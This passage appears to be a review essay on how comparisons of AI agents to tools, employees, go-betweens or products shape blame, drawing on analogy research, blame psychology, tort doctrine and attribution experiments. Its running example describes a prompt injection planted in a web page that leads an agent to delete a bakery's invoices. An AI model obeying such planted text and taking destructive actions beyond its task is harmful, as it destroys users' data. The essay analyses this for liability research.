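# How competing analogies shape judgments of blame when AI agents cause harm

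## How analogies affect blame, and what the law says about intervening acts

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, browsing the web or buying things. When those actions cause harm, people deciding who is at fault tend to compare the agent to something they already know how to judge: a tool that slipped, an employee who made a mistake, a go-between who passed on someone else's message, or a product with a manufacturing defect. Each comparison usually leads people to blame a different party. Blame here means the judgment that someone is at fault for a harm, which differs from judging that they caused it and from making them pay compensation. Psychologists have theories of how analogies affect reasoning and how people arrive at blame, and courts have rules, most of them far older than computers, for harms that result from a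 series of actions by different people.

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper who works for a bakery asks an AI agent to merge duplicate entries in the bakery's accounts. The agent looks up the procedure on a web page. The page's author has inserted a line between two ordinary instructions, telling AI agents to empty the accounts folder first. The agent does so, deleting three years of the bakery's invoices. Security researchers call this kind of line a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI agent reads that the agent may mistake for an instruction from its user.

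Several parties could be blamed for the loss. The content author, who wrote the page, planted the line. The bookkeeper, who is the user, gave the AI agent its task and permission to delete files, then went to lunch. The vendor built and sold an AI agent that follows instructions on strangers' web pages. If an accounting firm had offered the agent to the public under its own name, that firm would be the deployer and could be blamed too. Some people would blame the model itself. The bakery, which suffered the loss, kept no second copy of its invoices. These facts are compatible, and each helped cause the loss, so they do not determine who is to blame. People's judgments can therefore depend on which comparison they use.

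### How a comparison supplies a culprit

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner developed the standard account of how people interpret analogies. She distinguished attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). People who hear that the atom is like the solar system carry over the relations and drop the attributes, so they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus but not that the nucleus is yellow.

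Listeners carry over only some of the relations in an analogy. When an atom is compared to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, but not that it is hotter. Gentner's explanation is that the difference in mass belongs to a connected system and the difference in heat does not. Mass affects how the bodies attract each other and which of them revolve, and a change in one part of the system changes the rest. She called the preference for connected relations the systematicity principle. Most of the connections are relations such as "causes" or "implies", which link one relation to another.

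In the analogy "the AI agent is like an employee", her rules match the employer with the bookkeeper and the employee with the AI agent. They drop whatever is true of the employee alone, such as PAID(employee) or TIRED(employee), but keep the relation DIRECTS(employer, employee), which becomes DIRECTS(bookkeeper, AI agent). Most people also know that directing an employee makes the employer answer for damage (CAUSE[DIRECTS(employer, employee), ANSWERS-FOR(employer, damage)]), and this link carries over too. The bookkeeper now answers for the invoices, even though nobody has yet asked how much she directed the agent.

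In *Analogy*, a recent summary of the field, Gentner (2025) describes how people fill in whatever the familiar case contains and the new case seems to lack, and calls these additions candidate inferences. Calling an AI agent an employee suggests that it has a supervisor, while calling it a tool suggests someone holding it, a go-between suggests a sender, and a product suggests a factory. These inferences can be wrong, and Gentner lists the tests they should pass: the structures of the two cases must match consistently, the inference must not contradict what is already known about the new case, and if the reasoner has a goal, the inference should be relevant to it.

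The employee comparison has trouble meeting the first test, a consistent mapping, which pairs each party with exactly one counterpart. An ordinary employer sets the worker's task and also trains, corrects and dismisses the worker. In the bakery's case, the bookkeeper set the task, but she did not train the AI agent and could not have retrained it, while the vendor could have. The bookkeeper and the vendor therefore share the employer's role, and the comparison alone does not settle which of them should have it.

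People mostly recall cases that look similar to the one in front of them, and are poor at recalling cases that share only its structure. Experts in a field do better because they have learned to see the structure. Gentner reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015) in which participants had to argue a point about a scenario whose structure matched that of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% drew on the film, compared with 30% when only the structure matched. An AI agent that takes requests in plain English and reports back politely resembles a colleague on the surface, so "employee" will probably occur to people early, whether or not it fits best.

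### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

The best-known experiments on whether such comparisons change judgments did not involve AI. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking" in its neighborhoods, and half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighborhoods. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then proposed responses, which coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (root causes, schools, jobs). Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that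 had influenced them most, and nearly all the others named the statistics.

In four further experiments in the same paper, Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested when the metaphor makes a difference. In the first, only one word in the opening sentence differed, "beast" or "virus", and the gap remained, at 71% against 54%. In the second, they took the metaphor out of the report and had people supply a synonym for "beast" or "virus" beforehand. The gap vanished (64% against 65%), so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. In the third, participants chose a topic to investigate further, and 40% of the beast readers picked police or prisons, against 22% of the virus readers. In the fourth, they moved the metaphor from the first sentence of the report to the last and found no effect on what people chose to investigate. They interpret this as showing that a metaphor works by shaping how people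 take in the facts that follow it. If that holds for accidents with AI agents, the first published description of an incident would influence people more than a later correction, although the evidence is a null result from fewer than 200 people.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) criticized the design of Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2013 follow-up paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, in which readers chose from five listed policies instead of writing their own. They objected that the report contained other figurative phrases ("defense systems have weakened", "succumbed") that could support either metaphor, that no group had read a neutral version, and that nobody had measured what people thought before reading. They therefore added a version that called crime only "a problem", wrote a second text without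 the supporting figures of speech, and in two of their four experiments asked for policy preferences both before and after reading.

Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 people, preference for enforcement on a scale from 0 to 2 averaged 1.05 among those who read about crime as a beast, 1.09 among those who read about it as a virus and 1.10 among those who read about it as a problem. Reading about crime did increase this preference, whatever the metaphor. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. The researchers acknowledged that their first three experiments, with about 250 people each, had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran the larger fourth experiment.

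The reply depended on how one of the five policies was classified. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) asked a new sample to rate each policy from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). The score for "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach" fell from 59 in their earlier ratings to 37, while the other four scores barely changed. Steen and colleagues had counted this policy as enforcement, following the older practice. When it is counted as reform, the original pattern reappears in the pooled data from the largest Steen experiment and a new one (876 people in total), with enforcement chosen by 34.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor.

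A recoding after the results are in deserves some suspicion, especially here, because under the old coding the same pooled data showed virus readers leaning towards *enforcement*. The direction of the effect depended on how one ambiguous answer option was coded. A new experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. It dropped that option and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and school reform. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of beast readers and 53.4% of virus readers, a difference that just passes the usual statistical threshold (p = .039). Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, also repeated the 2011 study in German, and FORRT's entry on *Metaphors We Think With*, part of a public register of replications, records the attempt as successful.

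Metaphors probably do affect people's choices, but less than it first seemed. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that a metaphor produced larger differences than those between Democrats and Republicans. But in their own data from the two-option experiment, party made a difference of 22 percentage points and the metaphor made a difference of less than 8. None of these studies measured blame. They show that a comparison can influence which remedy people choose for crime, a subject on which most people already had opinions. People have had less time to form opinions about AI agents, so a comparison might influence them more, but we can't determine that from the crime experiments.

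### Why lawyers have to argue for the likeness

Lawyers choose their metaphors openly, unlike readers of a crime report, who pick one up without noticing, and the choice can matter a great deal. Calo's *Robots as Legal Metaphors* gives the example of email. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the state, protects an email more or less depending on whether a judge sees it as more like a letter or more like a postcard. Both comparisons are accurate, since an email travels to an addressee, as a letter does, and people who handle it on the way may be able to read it, as they could a postcard.

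Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) is the classic description of how judges in common-law countries work with such likenesses. A judge notices a similarity between an old case and a new one, states the rule that decided the old case, and applies it to the new one. The first step is the weak point, since any two cases are alike in countless ways. Cass Sunstein, in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993), stressed that the similarity must be relevant, and that judges need a principle to determine which similarities are relevant because the facts alone cannot settle it. Scott Brewer went further in *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996), arguing that a legal analogy has rational force only if its user can state a rule linking the shared features to the outcome and give reasons for that rule.

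Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, builds on this literature for accidents caused by AI. Scholars had by then compared AI to products, domestic and wild animals, slaves, "electronic persons" and legal agents, who are people or companies authorised to act for another, the principal. Lior argues that choosing among these analogies is a policy decision that resemblance alone cannot settle. She chooses the legal agent because of incentives. The AI cannot pay for the damage and the victim can do little to prevent it, but whoever controls the AI can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. She concludes that this person should be liable, much as an employer is for an employee.

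The argument illustrates the method well because its reasoning about incentives holds even without the word "agent". Likewise, someone who thinks the vendor is better placed than the user to prevent accidents can accept Lior's principle and arrive at the product comparison. Lior acknowledges that more than one principle is usually available and that people's attitudes influence the analogies they propose. She also quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1926 warning about metaphors in law: "starting as devices to liberate thought, they end often by enslaving it". His case, too, was about whether one party had to pay for what another did, in this instance a parent company for an accident on its subsidiary's streetcar line.

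In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2016), Richards, a lawyer, and Smart, a roboticist, urge lawmakers to reject "at all costs" the idea that robots are just like people, and that a robot with a human shape differs meaningfully from one without. They call this idea the Android Fallacy. In Gentner's terms, people mistake a match of attributes (a face, a voice, fluent sentences) for a match of relations. Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, which draws on an interview with Smart, explains one way the mistake arises. A robot's sensors pick up differences that people miss, such as half a degree of temperature. When the robot acts differently because of them, an onlooker who noticed no change thinks it seems to have a will of its own. The bakery's bookkeeper could make a similar mistake about the invoices if she never saw the line on the web page and knew only that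 her AI agent had suddenly wiped a folder.

In the same interview, Smart suggests thinking of robots as a really fancy hammer instead. This is a sound defense against the Android Fallacy, but the hammer is also an analogy, and it implies a person using it. Anyone who adopts it moves towards blaming the user, and needs to justify that choice just as those who prefer the employee analogy do.

### From a harm to a judgment of blame

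Where an analogy can affect blame depends on what people consider before blaming someone. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes a "path model" in which people consider a series of questions in order, and the answer to each determines whether and how they go on to the next.

1. Did something happen that violates a norm? The loss of the invoices qualifies.
2. Did someone cause it? If nobody did, people may be angry or sad, but they have no one to blame.
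3. Did that person bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the reasons? Good reasons reduce blame to a minimum and bad ones raise it to the maximum.
5. If not, should the person have prevented it? This is the question of duty, which Malle and his co-authors call obligation.
6. And could the person have prevented it? This is the question of capacity.

The fourth question applies only to intentional acts, and the fifth and sixth only to unintentional ones. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) made the same distinction in an earlier version of the theory. In the bakery's case, the content author acted intentionally. People will blame him heavily if he planted the line as a joke, but some will blame him less if he meant to stop AI agents from copying his site against his wishes. The bookkeeper, the vendor and the bakery did not intend the harm, so their blame depends on duty and capacity.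 Should the bookkeeper have watched, and would she have understood what she saw in time to stop it? Could the vendor have built an AI agent that ignores orders from web pages?

An analogy can affect blame at each of these points. The "tool" analogy affects the question of cause, because people looking for who did it look past a hammer to the person who used it. "Employee" affects the question of duty, because supervisors have a duty to supervise. "Product" bears on capacity and draws attention to the vendor's design choices. "Go-between" directs attention back to intention, specifically that of whoever composed the message. To blame the AI agent itself, people have to be willing to say that it intended something, or that it had a duty and could have met it, and comparing it to a human worker makes both easier to say.

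Malle and colleagues also separate blame from the judgment that an act was wrong. A person can say "it's just wrong" without giving a reason, but others won't accept "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why," because blame damages its target and they expect grounds for it. A later restatement of the model, *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, describes communities as setting standards of evidence for blame. An analogy can look like grounds for blame. Calling the bookkeeper the AI agent's supervisor sounds like a reason to blame her, but it only asserts a duty that someone still has to establish.

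In a published response, *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman and a co-author argue that blame may be part of a loop in which people imagine how things might have gone otherwise, judge causes accordingly, and may then change their view of the cause once they have assigned blame. On that view, people choose some analogies after they have assigned blame. Someone already angry with the vendor, for example, will find it natural to talk about defective products. An experiment can rule this out by assigning descriptions at random, but a lawsuit cannot, because each side picks the comparison that suits it.

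### Acts that come in between

Courts ask many of the same questions and have answered some of them. In American law, a claim for negligence, or harm done through carelessness, generally has five parts: a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damage. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) list these parts in a study of harms involving AI.

Factual causation usually means but-for causation, where the harm would not have happened without the cause. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist who would otherwise have ridden through unhurt, running the light is a but-for cause of her injury. The problem is that too many things pass this test. The friend who invited the cyclist to lunch is also a but-for cause. In the bakery's case, the planted line, the permission to delete, the vendor's design and the missing copy are all but-for causes.

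Proximate cause narrows the many but-for causes of a harm to those close enough to it, usually judged by foreseeability, for the law to impose liability. Suppose a plumber leaves a joint loose and the flat below floods. The plumber is liable for the water damage because it is a foreseeable result of a loose joint. Now suppose the tenant spends the night at a hotel because of the flood, and she is hurt when lightning strikes the hotel. She would have been at home but for the loose joint, yet no court would hold the plumber liable for her injury, because a loose joint doesn't make lightning more likely.

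Blame is harder to assign when another person acts between the first wrong and the harm. Lawyers call this an intervening act, and most intervening acts don't free the earlier wrongdoer from liability. If a building crew leaves a trench in the pavement open and unlit, and one pedestrian accidentally knocks another into it in the dark, the crew is still liable because people do bump into each other on pavements. An intervening act that does free the earlier wrongdoer is called a superseding cause.

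The most influential account of when an intervening act breaks a causal chain is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argued that a free, deliberate and informed human act ordinarily breaks the chain, and the search for the cause stops there. In their example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken. As the flames are about to die out, a second man, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The second man caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without the first. All three conditions matter. If the second man had thought he was pouring water, his act would not have been informed and would not have broken the chain. Psychologists have found that lay people also tend to favor the deliberate act when they judge chains of human causes.

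Someone else's free and deliberate act does not excuse a person whose job was to prevent it. In *Stansbie v Troman*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1948, a decorator was working alone in a client's house. He went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the client had asked him to lock it, and a thief walked in and took her jewellery. The theft was free and deliberate, but the decorator was still liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of case law that courts often follow, states the general rule that if a person's conduct is negligent because someone else is likely to act in a certain way, that act does not excuse the negligent person, even if it is a crime.

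Whether the vendor and the bookkeeper are liable depends largely on which of these two rules applies. The content author wrote the line deliberately. If neither the vendor nor the bookkeeper had a duty to guard against hostile text on web pages, the case resembles the example of petrol on the bracken, and only the content author is liable. If the vendor did have that duty, the case resembles the example of the thief at the unlocked door, and the vendor is liable too. Comparing the agent to an employee or a product doesn't settle which rule applies, but it does affect whose duty people think to ask about.

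The AI agent's own act also came between the planted line and the loss. Hart and Honoré wrote about human beings, and people may or may not be prepared to find freedom, deliberation and knowledge in software. Someone who thinks of the AI agent as a tool will see no intervening act. Someone who thinks of it as a go-between may recall the criminal law rule that when an innocent agent, a person without guilt, carries out another's crime, the instigator is the one who committed it. But someone who pictures a colleague reading the line, thinking it over and going ahead has described something close to a free and informed decision, which on Hart and Honoré's principle would break the causal link to everyone who acted earlier. The Android Fallacy could do real harm here. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an AI system is not a legal person under current American tort law and can neither be a defendant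 nor compensate anyone, so if the chain of causes stops at the AI agent, the bakery has nobody to sue.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. This rule does not depend on the chain of causes, so an employee's intervening act does not release the employer from liability. Strict liability for defective products likewise requires no proof of carelessness. Someone who compares an AI agent to an employee or a product may therefore correctly identify who should pay but still be mistaken about who is to blame.

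Courts today also have less need to find a single culprit than they did when Hart and Honoré were writing. Most American states now have some form of comparative fault, which divides a loss among the parties, including the injured person, by their percentages of fault. A jury could assign 60% to the content author, 25% to the vendor and 15% to the bakery for failing to keep a copy. In *Barry v. Quality Steel Products* (2003), Connecticut's Supreme Court dropped the doctrine of superseding cause for most negligence cases, reasoning that dividing fault by percentage serves the doctrine's purpose better. It kept the doctrine for unforeseeable intentional harms and crimes. An analogy can now affect the result without fully persuading the jury. It can shift ten percentage points of fault from one party to another, which is about the size of effect the crime experiments would lead one to expect.

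Applied to the bakery's invoices, the four common comparisons sort the candidates as follows.

| Comparison | Whom it points to | Fact it makes salient |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user | Who set the AI agent going, and with what permissions |
| Employee | Whoever counts as the employer: the user or the deployer | Whether anyone gave proper instructions and checked the work |
| Go-between | The content author | Who wrote the planted line, and why |
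| Product | The vendor | Whether a safer design would have ignored the line |

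## Tool or artist: experiments that change only how the AI is described

On October 25, 2018, Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate of $10,000. A machine-learning algorithm had generated the image, and the auction house advertised it as "not the product of a human mind", but many people had contributed to it. Obvious, an art collective in Paris, chose the image, printed it, put it up for sale and kept all the money. The researcher Ian Goodfellow had invented the type of algorithm, and others had developed the version that produced the portrait. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, had published code for making Renaissance-style pictures with it, which Obvious seems to have reused with few changes.

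Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based two experiments on this sale. In both, people read about a picture made with an AI and then said who was responsible for it. Earlier researchers had asked similar questions about self-driving cars. A common expectation was that the more an AI looks like a person, the less responsible all the humans around it will seem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", though it notes that the field lacks controlled long-term research on the effects of such language.

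### The artist loses responsibility and the technologist gains it

In the first experiment, 127 people recruited online read a story with five parties. Thousands of people upload photos to a website. Timmy, a technologist, writes a program called ELIZA, which blends those photos into a ghost and adds it to a news picture. Alice is the artist who works with ELIZA, and Casey is the curator who picks one image and takes it to auction. Some participants read that the work sold for $400,000, and others read that a court imposed a $400,000 fine because the work violated copyright. Participants rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 7 and divided the $400,000 among the humans. They also answered four questions about ELIZA, such as how smart it was and how much it had planned the artwork.

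Participants who scored above the median in seeing ELIZA as human-like gave it an average responsibility of 4.75 out of 7, against 3.03 among the rest. The correlation was stronger when the story ended in a fine (0.50) than when it ended in a sale (0.21). The same people also gave more responsibility to the technologist and the public, and about as much as everyone else to the artist. Part of this could be a habit of choosing high numbers, since participants answered all these questions on 7-point scales. To find out whether seeing an AI as human-like changes who gets the responsibility, Epstein and colleagues had to control how people saw it.

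The second experiment, with 320 participants, varied how the AI was described. In one version, the program was ImageBrush, "a tool that humans use to make art". Alice planned the picture and the software carried out simple commands. In the other, it was SARA, a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks", with minor help from Alice. Participants assigned more responsibility to SARA than to ImageBrush (t = 2.59, where a value beyond about 2 in either direction passes the usual statistical threshold). When the program was SARA, they assigned less responsibility to Alice (t = −3.38) and more to Timmy, who wrote the program (t = 3.16).

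Participants divided the money in the same pattern. Those who read about SARA assigned less of the $400,000 to Alice and more to Timmy, and whether the sum was an award or a fine made no detectable difference. The amounts assigned to the curator and the public did not change significantly. In both versions, participants held the artist most accountable, then the curator, the technologist and the public, so the description changed only the gaps between them.

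The technologist's gain is surprising, but it makes sense if people regard a program that plans pictures as a bigger achievement, or a bigger risk, than one that obeys commands, and so think its maker did more. In the case of the bakery's deleted invoices, calling the AI agent a tool would leave the bookkeeper with most of the responsibility, while calling it a creative colleague would reduce her share and increase the vendor's. Advertising that makes an AI agent sound independent would therefore hurt a vendor hoping to blame its product, because it would also remind people who built the agent.

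The two stories differ in who does the work as well as in tone. Alice decides how to make the ghost, collects the photos and combines them when she uses ImageBrush, whereas SARA does all this for her. A participant who gave Alice less responsibility in the second story may have been influenced by the human-like description of the software, or may simply have noticed that Alice did less work. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's behavior and the human-like language changed together, and they recommend that later studies separate them.

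Changing what the AI does in a scenario can by itself have a large effect on judgments of responsibility. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which the AI played a small, medium or large part. Between the smallest part and the largest, the AI's rated responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76 on a 7-point scale, and the human's fell from 5.56 to 3.87. The scenarios stated who had authority and who could intervene, so participants were largely repeating what they had read, which is not a bias. If Epstein's participants were also responding to the behavior described, their experiment is better evidence of how people judge an artist who delegates than of how a label affects blame.

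### Changing only the grammar

A cleaner test needs two texts that report the same events. Linguists have long argued that the subject of a sentence such as "she toppled the candle" sounds like someone acting on purpose. In an earlier study of blame for a human, Fausey and Boroditsky had readers judge a restaurant fire that started when a Mrs. Smith reached for a napkin. Readers told that she "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, than readers told that "the candle toppled." Another team later replicated the result.

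Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tried the same thing with a chatbot. In their story, "Dr. A.I.", made by the company Health A.I., recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who follow the advice end up in hospital and one dies. In the first version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the second, a recommendation for the cure "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company is the subject of more of the text. The participants were 122 students at the University of South Carolina, after the researchers excluded 35 who had not finished or had badly misremembered the story. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients, and their own experience with AI, from 1 to 100.

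The average ratings hardly differ. The company received 72 in the "made an error" version and 69 in the "was generated" version, the AI 50 and 49, and the patients 43 and 42. Petersen and Almor had predicted that the "made an error" wording would lower the company's responsibility, but the company's average was slightly higher in that version. They point out that averages summarize these answers badly, because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. But the medians also hardly differ, at 72 and 71 for the company and 50 in both versions for the AI.

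An effect appears only in a statistical model that lets the influence of the wording vary with a student's experience of AI. In that model, students with little experience gave Dr. A.I. more responsibility when it "made an error", and more experienced students did not (p = .032). Petersen and Almor's explanation is that novices have no mechanical picture of how an AI works, so they adopt whatever picture the wording suggests. This is reasonable, and they had predicted the result. They also conclude that the first wording led students at every level of experience to hold the company less responsible.

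The second conclusion goes too far. When a model lets the effect of the wording vary with experience, its coefficient for the wording alone (here p = .036) applies only to students at one particular level of experience. The company's two coefficients also have opposite signs, so the effect of the wording weakens as experience rises and may reverse. A reduction for all students should have shown up in the averages.

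The sample is little help in deciding. Petersen and Almor stopped recruiting when their measure of effect size had barely changed for fifteen students in a row. But in a sample of more than a hundred, one more student rarely changes such a measure much, and their measure also included the effect of experience, which was strong on its own. Most of the "experienced" students were experienced only compared with the others, since the median self-rating was 10 out of 100. The texts also differ in more than grammar, because only one contains the word "error".

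So the study tentatively supports the claim that grammar affects how novices judge the AI, but offers very little support for the claim that it protects the company. Its firmest result is the gap between the least experienced quarter of students, who gave the AI an average of 60, and the most experienced quarter, who gave it 34. That gap is visible without a statistical model and is far larger than any effect of the wording.

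### Dividing blame and rating it separately

Claims that blame "shifts" from a company to its AI assume that blaming the AI more means blaming the company less. Whether an experiment finds this can depend on how researchers ask the question. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used two methods and got different results.

In Joo's first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, including one in which photo software labeled Black people as gorillas. They divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received about 8% on average, compared with 40% for the programmer and 35% for the company. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

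Joo then varied how human the AI sounded. In the third study, 101 people read that an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. About half read that the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar" who was aware of his situation and could make intentional decisions. The others read only about an AI or an algorithm. Everyone divided 100% among five parties. In the second study, 163 people read about an AI that had prioritized the wrong people for vaccines or censored important news. In the human-like version, the AI was a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a favorite film. Participants rated how much each party was at fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

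| Party | Share of 100%, plain AI | Share of 100%, human-like AI | Rating from 1 to 7, plain AI | Rating from 1 to 7, human-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Company | 29.5 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Programmer | 22.5 | 25.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Team managing the AI | 31.0 | 30.1 | not included | not included |
| Government | 11.2 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

People blamed the AI more when it was described in human terms, whether they divided a total amount of blame among the parties or rated each party separately. The company's share of the total fell, but its separate rating did not. If anything, that rating rose, though the difference could be due to chance (p = .08).

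Much of this follows from how shares are calculated. Each party's share is the strength of the blame it receives divided by the total for all parties. Suppose someone blames the content author in the bakery's case with a strength of 6, the vendor with 3 and the bookkeeper with 1, giving shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. A vivid description then persuades this person to blame the AI agent too, with a strength of 2, and changes nothing else. The total rises to 12 and the vendor's share drops to 25%, even though the person blames the vendor as much as before. On separate scales, the vendor would still score 3, and a researcher would report no shift in its blame.

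With a fixed total, any rise in the AI's share must lower someone else's. Joo's hypothesis did not specify whose. The evidence that the company's share fell is weak because the drop is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts a change in only one direction (p = .045). A two-tailed test would give about .09. The company also lost more than the AI gained, and the programmer's share rose slightly, so this is not a simple transfer from company to machine. Joo advises caution because the result depends on the measure. The two studies also used different stories, and a stricter comparison would ask people who had read the same story both questions.

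Neither method suits every purpose. A jury that applies comparative fault has to divide 100% of the fault, so lowering one party's share raises what another owes, whatever the jurors feel. Where the law does not let jurors assign a share to the AI, they have to divide the full 100% among the other parties. Public anger and regulatory fines have no fixed total. Newspaper readers can be furious with the vendor and the content author at once, and a regulator can fine one company without reducing what another owes. A company whose share of the blame falls in a survey that makes people divide 100% may be no better off with its customers.

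The distinction also changes how to read the ghost pictures. Epstein and colleagues had people rate responsibility on separate scales, so nothing forced Alice's rating down when SARA's went up, or Timmy's up when Alice's went down, and those shifts are real changes in judgment. The money was a fixed sum divided only among the humans, because the AI cannot receive any. Every dollar that participants withheld from Alice had to go to another human, so Timmy's gain in dollars is weaker evidence than his gain in the ratings.

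Even with separate scales, Joo's participants could compare the four parties, because they rated them one after another. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which reports experiments on blame for superiors and their subordinates, raises the possibility that people who judge only one party would blame it more, because harm makes them look for a culprit and they have only one to consider. News reports about AI accidents often present only one party.

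### A mere tool, but partly responsible

People don't blame a hammer for the harm done with it, so if they see an AI as a tool, they should not blame it either. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested whether people reason this way about an AI that only gives warnings. Its 746 participants read about a driver with an AI assistant that could warn of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or switched off, and the drive ended in a crash or a narrow escape. Participants rated separately how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).

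When the car crashed, participants rated the assistant 47 points higher if it had been active than if it had been off, and the driver 28 points lower. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's rating was 137 points higher if it had been active, about equal to the driver's, so people gave it credit more readily than blame. The pattern was the same for questions about blame and about causal influence. Participants still called the assistant a tool when asked what it was.

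Giving the assistant a voice instead of a vibrating wheel made no difference, which counts against the idea that human features attract blame. The label "AI" seems to have been enough to attract it. In a second experiment, 194 people read the same crash story with the assistant described as an ordinary device instead of an AI. The device's rating was 14 points lower when it was switched on than when it was off, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the researchers' model.

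Longin and colleagues conclude that a driver shares responsibility with an AI but not with a mechanical aid. The first claim is well supported. The second is less certain for the driver, because the driver's rating also fell by 17 points when the ordinary device was on. The researchers treat this as no effect, and the fall is not significant in their model (p = .156), but the interval they report for the raw difference excludes zero. The gap between this fall, in a sample of 194, and the 28-point fall with the AI, in a much larger sample, may not reflect a real difference. The clear effect of the word "AI" was on the assistant's rating.

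This complicates the idea that the word "tool" directs blame to the user. Longin's participants agreed that the assistant was a tool but, in Gentner's terms, did not carry over the relation that makes a user answer for everything a tool does. A vendor's lawyer who persuades a jury that an AI agent is a tool has therefore gained less than it seems. So has a user's lawyer who persuades them that it is more than a tool, because participants still held the driver in the story far more responsible for the crash than the machine.

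### Where the wording made no difference

*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a Vanderbilt University study, used a scenario in which an advisor on a healthcare platform gives wrong medical advice and a user loses money. Participants read about an AI described in humanized terms, the same AI described in mechanical terms, or a human advisor. The humanized wording had no significant effect, but participants blamed the human advisor significantly less than the AI and trusted the human more. Participants who attributed deeper human qualities to the AI also tended to blame the platform less. This is a correlation, like the one in Joo's first study, so it doesn't show whether they excused the platform because of how they saw the AI.

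The largest test of wording, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. People read seven or eight pages of news articles and company texts about language models or recommendation systems. Where one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible they were for the harm in short scenarios, such as one in which a restaurant chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Of the 815 people in the full sample, 97 instead read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

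Human-like language hardly changed the rankings. When the researchers pooled the results for both technologies, the evidence favored no effect on the rank of the user, the developer or the AI. For language models alone, the evidence favored no effect on the developer's rank and was inconclusive for the user and the AI. Hou and colleagues included the warnings to check that a single reading session could change people's opinions. Participants who read the warnings did come away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society, but the ranks of the user and the developer did not change. This check shows that the method can detect changes in opinion, but not that it can detect changes in how people assign responsibility.

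Rankings can also miss changes in blame. Someone who would assign 60% to the developer, 30% to the user and 10% to the AI could move to 50%, 30% and 20% without changing the order, and that change is larger than the one Joo found for the AI. The texts also described AI in general, and participants then all read the same descriptions of the harms. In the crime experiments, a metaphor had no effect unless it described crime itself. An article that makes AI sound human may likewise have little effect on blame for a particular accident, even if an account of the accident in the same style would have more.

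The participants in all these experiments had nothing at stake. They read about an artist, a doctor or a driver and had nothing further to do, whereas a manager who hears an AI called an employee still has to check its work.

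## Tool or employee: managers checking the same documents

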